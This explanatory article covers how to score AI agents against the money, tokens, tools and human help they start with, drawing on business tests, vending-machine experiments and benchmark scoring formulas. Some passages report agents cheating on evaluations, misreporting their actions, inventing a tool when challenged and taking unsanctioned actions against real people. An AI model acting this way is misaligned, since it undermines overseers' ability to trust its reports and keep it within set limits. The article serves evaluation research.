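# Scoring AI Agents Against the Resources They Started With

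## What it means to score an agent against its starting resources

Scoring an AI agent against its starting resources means judging its result relative to the money, computing power, time, attempts, tools, information and human help it had to work with. The need for this is clearest when the result is a sum of money. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, proposed such a test in July 2023. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, he suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months".

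Suleyman called it the Modern Turing Test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. He thought that language models had nearly passed Turing's test, or already had, and that this showed little about what they could get done. To pass his version, an AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. He wrote that something like this could be "as little as two years away". *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that two and a half years later he was still describing it as the next milestone to watch for, and had added the word "legally" to the task.

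The pass mark can be read in several ways. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* took it to mean turning $100,000 into $1 million, a gain of $900,000. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* took it to mean a profit of $1 million, which would leave the agent with $1.1 million. The wording even allows $1 million in sales, which an agent could reach while losing money on every order. Suleyman later spoke of a "10X return on investment", which fits Fortune's reading best, in an interview for *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* in Metatrends, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's newsletter. But even with the sum settled, the test compares only the money at the start with the money at the end, so it can miss a lot that isn't recorded as money.

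### Agents, runs and open-ended tasks

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that connects the model to tools such as a browser or a payment system, feeds the results back to it, and repeats the process. The model and the scaffold together make up the agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats any test of an agent as a test of both, so a better score may come from a better scaffold around the same model.

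Models read and write text in units called tokens, often a short word or part of a longer one. Developers usually charge by the token, so the token count is a rough measure of how much computing an agent used. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from start to scoring. The same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next because a model's output varies even on the same task.

Many agent tests are pass-or-fail, such as those that run a program against a set of checks. An open-ended task, such as running a simulated shop or the businesses in Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench, has no single correct answer and no natural stopping point, so the evaluator scores how much the agent achieved. Starting resources matter more on open-ended tasks. Extra money or time adds nothing to the score once a program passes its checks, but a business's final balance has no upper limit, and a larger opening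 balance can raise it.

### What the pass mark leaves out

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has come fairly close to running Suleyman's test, though in a physical shop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April 2026 that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. By September, $60,000 was left. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found that revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that a café managed by an AI called Mona logs fewer than ten purchases most days, and that on many of those days its token bill matches or exceeds its sales.

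Suleyman doesn't specify in his instruction who pays for the agent's tokens. If the operator does, an agent could use $2 million worth of tokens to turn $100,000 into $1 million and still pass.

Human help is harder to count. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported, so the company carries a risk that an ordinary shopkeeper would carry alone. Accounts also differ on how much of the managing Luna does. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, "It's almost like I'm running the store". The SFGate reporter wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to consult "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.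 An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and we would need a record of who made each decision to tell how much of the shop's result is due to the agent.

An agent's starting resources also include its tools. Luna had a corporate credit card, internet access and premises in a good spot for passing trade. Without the card it could not have bought stock, however good its judgment. Suleyman listed connections to the internet, banks and manufacturers among the things developers were still building in 2023, but he did not specify in his instruction which of them the agent gets.

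Luck can also raise the score. Diamandis argues in Metatrends that an AI has already shown the feat to be possible, citing Truth Terminal, a bot that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its crypto wallet later passed $1 million, a twentyfold rise. The money came from memecoins, cryptocurrencies built around internet jokes, which Ayrey says neither he nor the bot created. The BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) traces the main one to an anonymous account with few followers, which replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a brand new coin. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, so its own activity contributed something to the gain. But this was one run, and the public seldom hears about the bots that didn't get rich. If twenty equally skilled bots each had an independent one-in-twenty chance of a windfall,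 there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them got it.

### Three kinds of starting resource

An agent's money can grow or shrink during a run, and whatever remains at the end is part of the result. The agent can only use up its tokens, hours and attempts, and the cap on each is the budget for it. The agent either has or lacks a given tool or piece of information, and using it does not deplete it.

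The type of starting resource determines which calculations make sense. The starting stock and the final stock are in the same unit, so an evaluator can subtract one from the other or divide one by the other. An allowance of tokens is in a different unit from a result in dollars, so the evaluator can calculate dollars earned per million tokens but can't subtract tokens from dollars. A web browser has no natural quantity, so the evaluator can either give it to every agent or compare results with and without it.

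How some resources should be classified depends on the rules of the test. If the agent pays for its own tokens, they are an expense like rent, and the final balance already reflects them. Human help is a standing condition if a clerk is always available, an allowance if the evaluator caps the hours, and a draw on the agent's stock of money if the agent pays the wages. An evaluator therefore has to settle who pays for what before choosing a formula.

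### Four ways to adjust a score

The most direct approach is to give every agent the same resources and compare the results without adjustment. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, works roughly this way on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. Human experts attempting the same tasks generally get the same instructions and means of acting. Even so, METR picks a scaffold to suit each model and checks afterwards that the model had enough tokens. Identical conditions could handicap a model that works badly with a particular scaffold, so "the same resources" tends to mean enough for each model, and someone has to judge what is enough. The comparison also holds only for the amounts of resources tested.

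An evaluator can instead fix the result and measure the resources an agent needs to reach it. An agent's required budget is the smallest amount of a resource with which it reaches a stated outcome at a stated success rate, such as the smallest sum with which it doubles its money in half of its runs. This measure suits cases where one threshold matters more than the rest of the scale. Finding the required budget takes many runs, and some agents never reach the threshold, however much they start with.

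METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses hours of human work to measure the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete. These hours are easy to mistake for the budget the agent needs. METR times skilled people on each task, fits an S-shaped curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% (or 80%, for a stricter version). OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to human time, not how long GPT-5 worked, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 also does not have even odds on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always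 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Running an agent at several levels of a resource and plotting its results against the amount gives a capability curve, which shows more than a single comparison. The curve shows where more of the resource stops helping and where one agent overtakes another, but it takes more runs because each point must be measured separately.

The simplest adjustment is to subtract the starting amount from the final amount, or to divide the final amount by the starting amount. Either calculation needs only a single run, so this is usually the only adjustment possible for a news story about an AI that made money. Both work only for a stock (an amount held at a given time), and they can lead to different conclusions.

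Suppose agent A turns $1,000 into $3,000 and agent B turns $100,000 into $150,000. A leads by ratio because it tripled its money, while B ended with 1.5 times its starting sum. B leads by gain because it made $50,000 and A made only $2,000. Both calculations are correct, but neither lets us predict how the agents would do if they swapped starting sums.

That depends on how they made the money. Suppose A resells underpriced second-hand goods in a market where only about $2,000 of profit is available in the time allowed, and B orders from factories with a $20,000 minimum order. Running each agent from both starting points would then give these results.

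| Starting money | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $102,000 | $150,000 |

When both agents start with the same sum, ranking them by gain or by ratio always gives the same order, but the winner changes from one row to the next, so their curves would cross on a plot. Which agent needs the smaller budget also depends on the target. A can gain $2,000 from a start of $1,000, whereas B needs at least $20,000 to do anything, but no starting sum would let A gain $50,000. The original pair of runs, A from the top row and B from the bottom, showed none of this.

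A's lead by ratio depended on the evaluator paying for the tokens, which cost $2,500 for A and $5,000 for B in the original runs. If the agents had paid these bills themselves, A's gain of $2,000 would have become a loss of $500, leaving it with half of its starting money. B would still have gained $45,000, and it would have led by ratio as well.

### Skill, or what the agent could bring about

Which adjustment to use depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. That could be the agent's skill or what the agent could do with the resources it might actually have, and a single score seldom measures both.

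To measure skill, an evaluator tries to isolate the agent's own contribution, which argues for equal resources, a record of any human help, and enough runs for luck to average out. If the evaluator wants to know what the agent could bring about, taking resources away can make the result misleading. If a company would give its agent $100,000, a credit card and two clerks, a test with $1,000 and no clerks measures a situation that nobody will face. Suleyman was explicit that he cared about what the machine could do, rather than whether it was "intelligent as such". The human approvals in his test are therefore acceptable, provided that real businesses would supply them too. Leaving out the token bill is harder to excuse, since a real business has to pay it.

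The number of attempts an agent gets is a resource, and its value depends on how much a failure matters. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds from the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three independent runs, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The first figure is relevant to someone who can discard failures and needs only one working result, and the second to a business that needs the agent to handle every customer properly.

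Luna's shop lost about $40,000 in five months, despite having a lease and a staff. That is fairly direct evidence of what the agent brought about in that setting, but much weaker evidence of its skill. There was only one run, the clerks' work is hard to separate from the agent's, and a human manager with the same premises and the same $100,000 might have lost more or less. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the loss was due to Luna's management or to the shop itself.

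## Listing what the agent was given and checking what it used

An evaluator can only adjust a score for resources that someone wrote down, and the best time to write them down is before the run. Afterwards, nobody can reliably reconstruct how many hours the staff spent helping. To check whether the agent broke the rules, the evaluator also needs a stated allowance to compare its actions with.

Evaluators have no settled format for recording what an agent was given and what it used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (2026), excludes agent tests from the scope of its best-practice document but notes that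 much of the advice applies to them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that includes the exact model, its reasoning budget, tools, retries, network access, costs and how often people intervened.

A usable record can be fairly short, with a line for each of ten resources.

| Resource | Unit | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Currency, including the value of stock and equipment | Opening amount, later additions and closing amount |
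| Tokens | Separate counts of new input, cached input and output | Cap and use |
| Hardware | Type and number of processors, memory, hours | What was available, and hours used |
| Clock time | Hours from start to finish, including waiting | Cap and use |
| Attempts | Runs, restarts and scored submissions | Cap and use |
| Feedback on correctness | Number of scores or verdicts, and how detailed they are | Cap and use |
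| Tools | A list, with permissions | What was available, and calls made |
| Internet access | Off, listed sites only, or open | The rule, and sites visited |
| Supplied information | A list of instructions, documents and examples | What was supplied, and what the agent opened |
| Human labour | Hours by type of work, paid and unpaid | Cap, use and who paid |

Recording only the cap on resources can hide large differences in what runs used. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) has one of the fuller records. Its agents had to find an efficient way to process millions of similar items, such as product listings. Every run had one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory, ten hours and five million tokens. On one task, two runs of Claude Sonnet 5 used 4.68 million and 1.00 million tokens. A run of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ended with nearly 4.95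 million tokens unused because the agent had mistaken the first 49 items for the entire set. Of the 60 runs, 21 ran out of tokens, eight of them before delivering the required file.

### Counting tokens

Token counts need more care than the other entries. At each step, the scaffold typically sends the model the history of the run so far, so the model processes the same text many times. Providers cache this text and charge less when it is reused. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens make up most of the cost of coding agents even with that discount.

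"Tokens used" can therefore mean several things. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) sets out three methods, which count cached input at a tenth of the normal rate, leave it out, or count it in full. Suppose a run has 200,000 tokens of new input, 5 million of cached input and 100,000 of output. Its total would be 800,000, 300,000 or 5.3 million respectively. Sonthalia and colleagues count cached input at a tenth but count output twice, which would give 900,000. An evaluator who records the raw count of each type can apply any of these weights later, which isn't possible from a weighted total alone.

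The record should also include prices. Under the same token cap, the average bill per run in *Agent in a Bottle* ranged from $0.22 for the cheapest model to $29.02 for Claude Opus 5.

A token count can miss some of the tokens an agent uses. An agent can write a program that calls a language model thousands of times, which moves much of the work out of the agent's own transcript. Sonthalia and colleagues counted these calls against the same budget and allowed each agent to call only its own model. Logs can also be incomplete. *NatureBench* (2026) lacked full output counts for some models, so it estimated them at one token per four characters and marked the affected figures. This is reasonable as long as readers don't treat small differences between estimated and exact counts as real.

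### Retries, feedback and known answers

Retries are easy to leave out because failed attempts usually don't appear in the headline result. If an agent makes five attempts at $2 each and two succeed, each success cost $5. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) calculates cost this way, dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) keeps one attempt per agent and task instead of the best of several. It handles crashes of the testing equipment separately but still counts runs that exhausted their budget in the total. This principle seems right to me for any efficiency measure, because we learn little about an agent from a crashed server, but running out of budget is part of its performance.

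Restarts also count as attempts. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open scientific problems, the evaluators set no time limit and relaunched each agent whenever it ended its session, so that it could reassess its work. An agent that tends to stop too early gains a lot from this, and in ordinary use somebody would have to notice that it had stopped and relaunch it.

Feedback on correctness is a separate resource from attempts. Suppose a task has ten equally plausible answers and the agent must hand in one. If it tries all ten privately without learning anything, its chance of being right is still 10%. If the evaluator tells it after each try whether the answer was correct, it can be certain of finishing with the right one. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) clearly states that agents could make up to ten scored submissions in 24 hours on one graphics processor and received only a single overall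 score each time. Its evaluators also ran every agent on every task both with and without a prepared set of papers and code, which let them assess the effect of supplying that information.

A model may have seen the problem or its solution in training, but this prior knowledge is harder to record because it has no natural unit. The evaluator can at least note when the task became public, when the model's training data ends, and whether the task resembles a well-known one. The scaffold can also contain answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the worked examples built into one agent included real test questions.

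An agent with internet access may find a published answer during the run, even if the answer was never in its training data. CAISI calls this solution contamination. It is a particular problem for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair old bugs in public software, because the real repairs are online. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), CAISI reports that it had run this test with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned of the difference by reading their transcripts, because the test's documentation did not specify a setting. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. *Into the Unknown* allows internet access because the scientists behind the original papers had confirmed that they knew of no published answers.

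### Project Vend's first phase

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the agent's instructions and a list of its tools, which is enough to fill in much of a resource record.

| Resource | What Claudius had | Charge to the shop |
|---|---|---|
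| Money | An opening balance, with bankruptcy below $0 | Already in the accounts |
| Tokens | A month of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None in the published instructions |
| Site and equipment | A fridge, baskets, a checkout tablet and storage | None in the published instructions |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes, Slack and control of prices | None in the published instructions |
| Physical labour | Andon Labs staff, for restocking and inspection | An hourly fee |
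| Advice | Answers from Andon Labs staff | Free |
| Supply | Andon Labs, acting as the wholesaler | The price of the goods |

The instructions have placeholders for the opening balance and hourly fee, so a reader can list these resources but can't tell the amounts from the instructions alone. The email tool could not send real emails. Claudius wrote to what it believed were wholesalers, and Andon Labs handled the orders. A real shopkeeper would have to find suppliers willing to reply and deliver.

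Claudius lost money, and the steepest drop came from buying metal cubes that it then sold below cost. A profit figure includes that loss but leaves out the free advice, the free premises and (apparently) the token bill, so the result looks better than it was. Suppose a similar shop makes $300 in a month after paying for ten hours of restocking. If staff also spend 15 unpaid hours answering questions and sorting out orders, and their time is worth $20 an hour, that unpaid work cancels out the $300 profit.

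The site also had disadvantages. The customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed talking Claudius into discounts, and Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that had it for free. A record should include these conditions too, since a manager in an ordinary office would not face all of them.

Advice can be worth far more than the time it takes to give. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with over $14,000 in total sales. One agent launched a "Happy Hour" in which it sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to supply a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a question about whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Those few messages may have saved the business from insolvency, but the accounts would not show them. Andon Labs staff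 also handled refunds and reviewed outgoing emails. None of the agents made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention", so there is even less evidence that they could manage a business alone.

### When everything changed at once

By December 2025 the shop was doing much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). It is hard to say why, because most of what Claudius had been given had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic rewrote the instructions and added a customer database, a web browser, reminders and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Another agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, and one called Clothius took over custom merchandise. The business also expanded to New York and London. Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout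 and acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it replied to a customer. It is less impressed by the chief executive, Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These judgments come from people who watched the shop closely, and they may well be right, but nobody measured each change separately. The staff who shopped there also grew tired of pressing for deals, which would probably have helped the old Claudius too.

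Testing every combination of the old and new model, instructions, tools and roles would take 16 vending machine setups. Running the old model with everything else new would have been a simpler way to learn how much the model mattered. Without that test, a dated list of changes still lets a reader see which ones came before an improvement, although several could have contributed to it.

The second phase also had new forms of help, including a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought, which made it easier to profit from engraved tungsten cubes. If the shop did not pay for the machine, the margin on each cube is overstated. Claudius still had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check every purchase, and Anthropic reports that the agents needed "a great deal of human support". Higher profits are good evidence that the combination of models, tools and people improved, but measuring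 how much less help the agent needed would require the staff's hours in both phases.

### Checking the logs

After the run, the evaluator compares the record of what the agent was given with the log to see whether the agent used anything outside its allowance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into what the agent received, what it did at each step, and what it submitted, together with the grader's judgment. Leaving out the instructions is a serious gap, because a reviewer who doesn't know the rules can't tell whether the agent broke one.

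An agent's own account of its tools is a poor substitute for a list made before the run. One of Andon Labs' vending agents, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. When staff challenged it, it gave a name and a list of inputs for the tool, which did not exist. An evaluator with a list of the agent's tools can settle such a question immediately.

An evaluator may also find from the log that the agent had less than intended. Kirgis and colleagues examined an airline customer-service test and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, including database errors and ambiguous instructions. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the low scores on the original test were partly due to its faulty tasks.

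Long logs are impractical for people to read in full, so evaluators increasingly use language models to flag suspicious passages and then check those by hand. Sonthalia and colleagues had a model review all 60 of their runs, and it judged 59 clean. In the remaining run, the agent was supposed to work out how to detect AI-written text but knowingly downloaded a detector that somebody had already trained partly on the test's data. That run still scored below one of Claude Opus 5's clean runs, so an evaluator who checked only the highest scores could have missed it.

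*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it unprompted in some cybersecurity runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates could be higher, since AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. When AISI asked the models about their actions, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time.

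These rates include attempts that failed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, though it can't rule out having missed a case. CAISI likewise found successful cheating relatively rare on most of its tests and attempts much more common.

A run in which the agent used a forbidden resource is not a valid measure of efficiency, because the stated allowance no longer describes what the agent used. CAISI suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose an agent succeeds within the rules in five of ten runs, fails in three, and reaches the goal by cheating in two. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and about 63% if the evaluator discards those runs. Discarding them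 overstates the success rate of an agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck, since it would probably have failed those runs anyway. If the evaluator publishes all three counts, readers can calculate the rate under the rule they prefer.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, which depends on how it succeeded. Some people would object that any win should count, because finding a shortcut is itself a capability. This objection is stronger when the resource would be available in real use. For example, AISI deliberately enabled internet access in one set of cybersecurity tests because a capable human attacker would have it. In that case, the evaluator should include the internet in the allowance from the start rather than excuse its use afterwards.

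The invalid run is still worth keeping as evidence about the agent's conduct. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a company credit card would want to know that it had ignored a limit in testing, even if it gained nothing by doing so. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. An efficiency score for those runs would be of little use, but the logs are important evidence about whether the agents stay within the limits people set.

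## Choosing the zero point and the top of the scale

A verified result is hard to interpret on its own. An agent that turns $10,000 into $18,000 has done well if a simple ordering rule would have ended with $12,000, and badly if the rule would have ended with $25,000. Evaluators therefore often place a result between a baseline, which counts as zero, and a ceiling, which counts as 100%:

score = (result − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

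With a baseline of $12,000 and a ceiling of $24,000, the agent's $18,000 scores 50%. Human-normalised Atari scores and the scores in METR's RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, have the same form.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Each task comes with a starting solution, and the baseline is the reward for submitting it unchanged. On the aircraft task the baseline is 0.227 and the ceiling is 1, so a raw reward of 0.60 becomes 48%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an average of 54.6% across all the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra averages 44.2%.

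Cole and colleagues also clip each score to the range 0 to 1, so anything below the baseline counts as 0% and anything above the ceiling as 100%. This stops a single extreme result from dominating the average, but it loses information. An agent that submits no aircraft gets a raw reward of 0, and one that returns the starting design gets 0.227, yet both score 0%. Because clipping can make unequal attempts tie, Cole and colleagues use the raw rewards to pick the best of several attempts.

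Clipping can also raise the average score of an erratic agent. If half of its results are 20 points above the baseline and half are 20 points below, its average is 0% without clipping and 10% with it. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune machine-learning programs, allows scores as low as −1 so that readers can see when an agent made things worse. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) sets 100 at the gold-medal threshold in data-science competitions and allows higher scores.

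On a single task, the choice of baseline and ceiling can't reverse the order of two agents, though clipping can make them tie, because the same formula applies to both scores. It can reverse their order in an average over several tasks, because a narrower gap between baseline and ceiling gives a task more weight. Suppose agent A scores 80 and 60 on two tasks and agent B scores 70 and 68. On a scale from 0 to 100, A leads on average by 70 to 69. But if random guessing earns 50 on the second task and the evaluator makes that the baseline, A's score there falls to 20% and B's to 36%, so B leads by 53 to 50.

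### What each baseline credits to the agent

The table shows how the $18,000 result would score against five baselines if the ceiling were the best published result, assumed here to be $24,000.

| Baseline | Ends with | Agent's gain | Score | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the money alone | $10,000 | +$8,000 | 57% | Acting was better than not acting |
| Random purchases | $6,000 | +$12,000 | 67% | The agent chose better than chance |
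| A fixed ordering rule | $12,000 | +$6,000 | 50% | The agent beat a simple routine |
| A human shopkeeper | $20,000 | −$2,000 | −50% | The agent beat that person |
| Best published result | $24,000 | −$6,000 | −25%, as a share of $24,000 | The agent advanced the state of the art |

An agent that does nothing can score surprisingly well, so evaluators need to measure its score rather than assume it is zero. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, a customer-service test in which some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes only five of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

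Sonthalia and colleagues set the zero point at the score for a file of uninformative answers, such as 50% confidence that a text is AI-written. They replace missing answers with the same uninformative ones, so an agent that delivers nothing scores the same as one that answers without looking at the question.

Setting the zero point at a random baseline removes the credit an agent would get by luck or just by finishing. In *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive psychology experiments, a script that pressed random valid keys averaged 31.31 out of 100, partly because it always reached the end. A raw score of 40 is therefore only about 13% of the way from random play to a perfect score.

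A fixed rule is usually a harder baseline than the opening balance, and it is fairer when somebody could use the rule instead of the agent. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) found that three models could finish a business simulation with more than the $1 million they started with, but that none matched a rule-based manager. Those three models succeeded if the baseline is the opening balance, but failed if it is the rule.

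A human baseline depends on the person's skill, time and tools, so an evaluator has to record those resources as well.

### The best published result and small denominators

*NatureBench* uses the best published result as its zero point. Its 90 tasks come from papers in Nature-family journals, and agents must develop their own methods without seeing the paper's. The score is the agent's improvement or shortfall relative to the published result, divided by the size of that result. Claude Opus 4.7 matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks, and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%. This baseline gives no credit for catching up with the field, so an agent that nearly reproduces the state of the art from scratch gets a slightly negative score.

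Dividing by the published result exaggerates differences when that result is close to zero. Suppose the published method is 95% accurate and the agent's is 91%. The agent's score is about −0.04. If the paper had reported error rates instead, 5% against 9%, the same performance would have scored −0.8.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a median score of −0.007 on *NatureBench* but a mean of −4.54, because a few tasks had huge negative scores. Its mean was lower than the older Claude Opus 4.6's (−2.02), although it matched the published result on more tasks. Failed submissions score −1, which is higher than the scores of some valid ones. GPT-5.5's mean was −3.14 over its valid submissions, and including its failures raised it to −2.81. *NatureBench* therefore uses the shares of tasks matched and surpassed as its main measures, with the median as a supplement.

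The standard formula has the same weakness when the baseline and ceiling are close together. With a baseline of 0.90 and a ceiling of 0.91, a result of 0.88 scores −200%, enough to cancel out ten other tasks at +20%. *AgentHPOBench* would limit that loss to −100%. Dropping tasks whose baseline leaves almost no room for improvement is a better remedy, where possible.

### Where the ceiling comes from

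Ceilings vary in how much guesswork they involve. Those in *OWE-Bench* have five different bases.

| Basis | Tasks | Example of a 100% score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Solving every chess puzzle |
| Engineering bound | 6 | Closing 95% of the gap to a processor's estimated speed limit |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Concrete frames 0.37% cheaper than the best-known design |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Drawing graphics with 6.64 times fewer instructions |
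| Authors' target | 2 | An aircraft that earns a hand-calibrated 100 points |

The ceiling for the graphics task comes from a cost model whose estimates range from a 3.7-fold to an 8.3-fold reduction in instructions. If scores rise linearly with the reduction factor, an agent that achieves a 3.5-fold reduction would score 44% with the chosen ceiling, 93% with the lowest and 34% with the highest. This uncertainty affects how far agents appear to be from the ceiling and how much the task counts in the average, but not the order of agents on the task.

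Even with an accurate ceiling, a score of 50% may not mean that an agent got halfway from the baseline to the ceiling. On five of the engineering-bound tasks, each halving of the remaining gap adds about 23 points, so an agent has to close 78% of the gap to score 50%. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks when a leading agent averaged at least two-thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling in trials. Scores are therefore low partly because of how they chose the tasks, and Fable's 54.6% doesn't mean that it can do about half of all engineering work. They warn that agents may be unable to reach some ceilings and may exceed others.

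A published record can be wrong too. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) takes its ceilings from prize-winning competition papers. One paper gave a top speed of 1.406 metres per second for a line of dragon dancers, but at that speed part of the dragon would move too fast, so the evaluators corrected the figure to 1.246. With zero speed as the baseline, an agent that found the true maximum would have scored only 89% against the uncorrected figure.

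Some evaluators set the top of the scale at a theoretical maximum or the score of a specially written program, rather than at a record. *Co-Design Gym* (2026), in which agents design both a robot's body and its controller, uses the highest reward that the rules allow, which makes some of its scores conservative. *Agentick* (2026) uses the score of a hand-coded "oracle" policy, so an agent that outperforms it scores above 1.

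When nobody knows the best attainable result, the evaluator can leave the top of the scale open. On such tasks, *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a study of optimisation problems, scores the result of a standard search method at 0.6, and better results approach 1 without reaching it. The scale does not depend on any of the agents being compared, so adding a stronger agent would not change the existing scores. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) likewise fixes both ends of the scale when each task is built, before the evaluators could see which choice would favour a particular agent.

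### Replacing one manager in a shared market

Choosing a baseline is harder when agents compete, because replacing one of them changes the results of the others. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies in one simulated market for 500 days, each managed by a different language model. Every company starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of stock. Once a week the managers can change their prices, orders, advertising, research and other spending. They see public market information and their own accounts, but not their rivals' accounts. All the models use the same scaffold and have the same weekly limits on replies, tokens and time.

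A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the initial value of $516,000. A score of zero therefore means the company broke even. Of the 216 results, 145 were negative.

Yan and colleagues also compare each model with a fixed rule in the same seat. They run the market with all eight models, then rerun it with the rule replacing each model in turn. The other seven models keep their seats, and the market starts from the same random seed, which controls chance events such as changes in demand. They run all nine line-ups under each of three seeds, for 27 runs in total. The rule keeps the catalogue prices, holds modest stocks and normally spends $175 a day on advertising, product development, reliability and customer support.

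The results below are in thousands of dollars. The last three columns show what changed when the model, rather than the rule, managed the company.

| Manager | Mean score | Own company | Seven rivals | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.94 | +116.36 | +350.33 | +466.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.44 | +131.55 | −221.22 | −89.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.04 | +23.28 | +133.64 | +156.92 |
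| Fixed rule | −47.30 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.50 | +13.62 | −97.82 | −84.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.79 | −53.09 | +108.87 | +55.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.33 | −54.96 | −518.29 | −573.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.36 | −327.00 | −131.05 | −458.05 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.88 | −460.22 | −179.67 | −639.88 |

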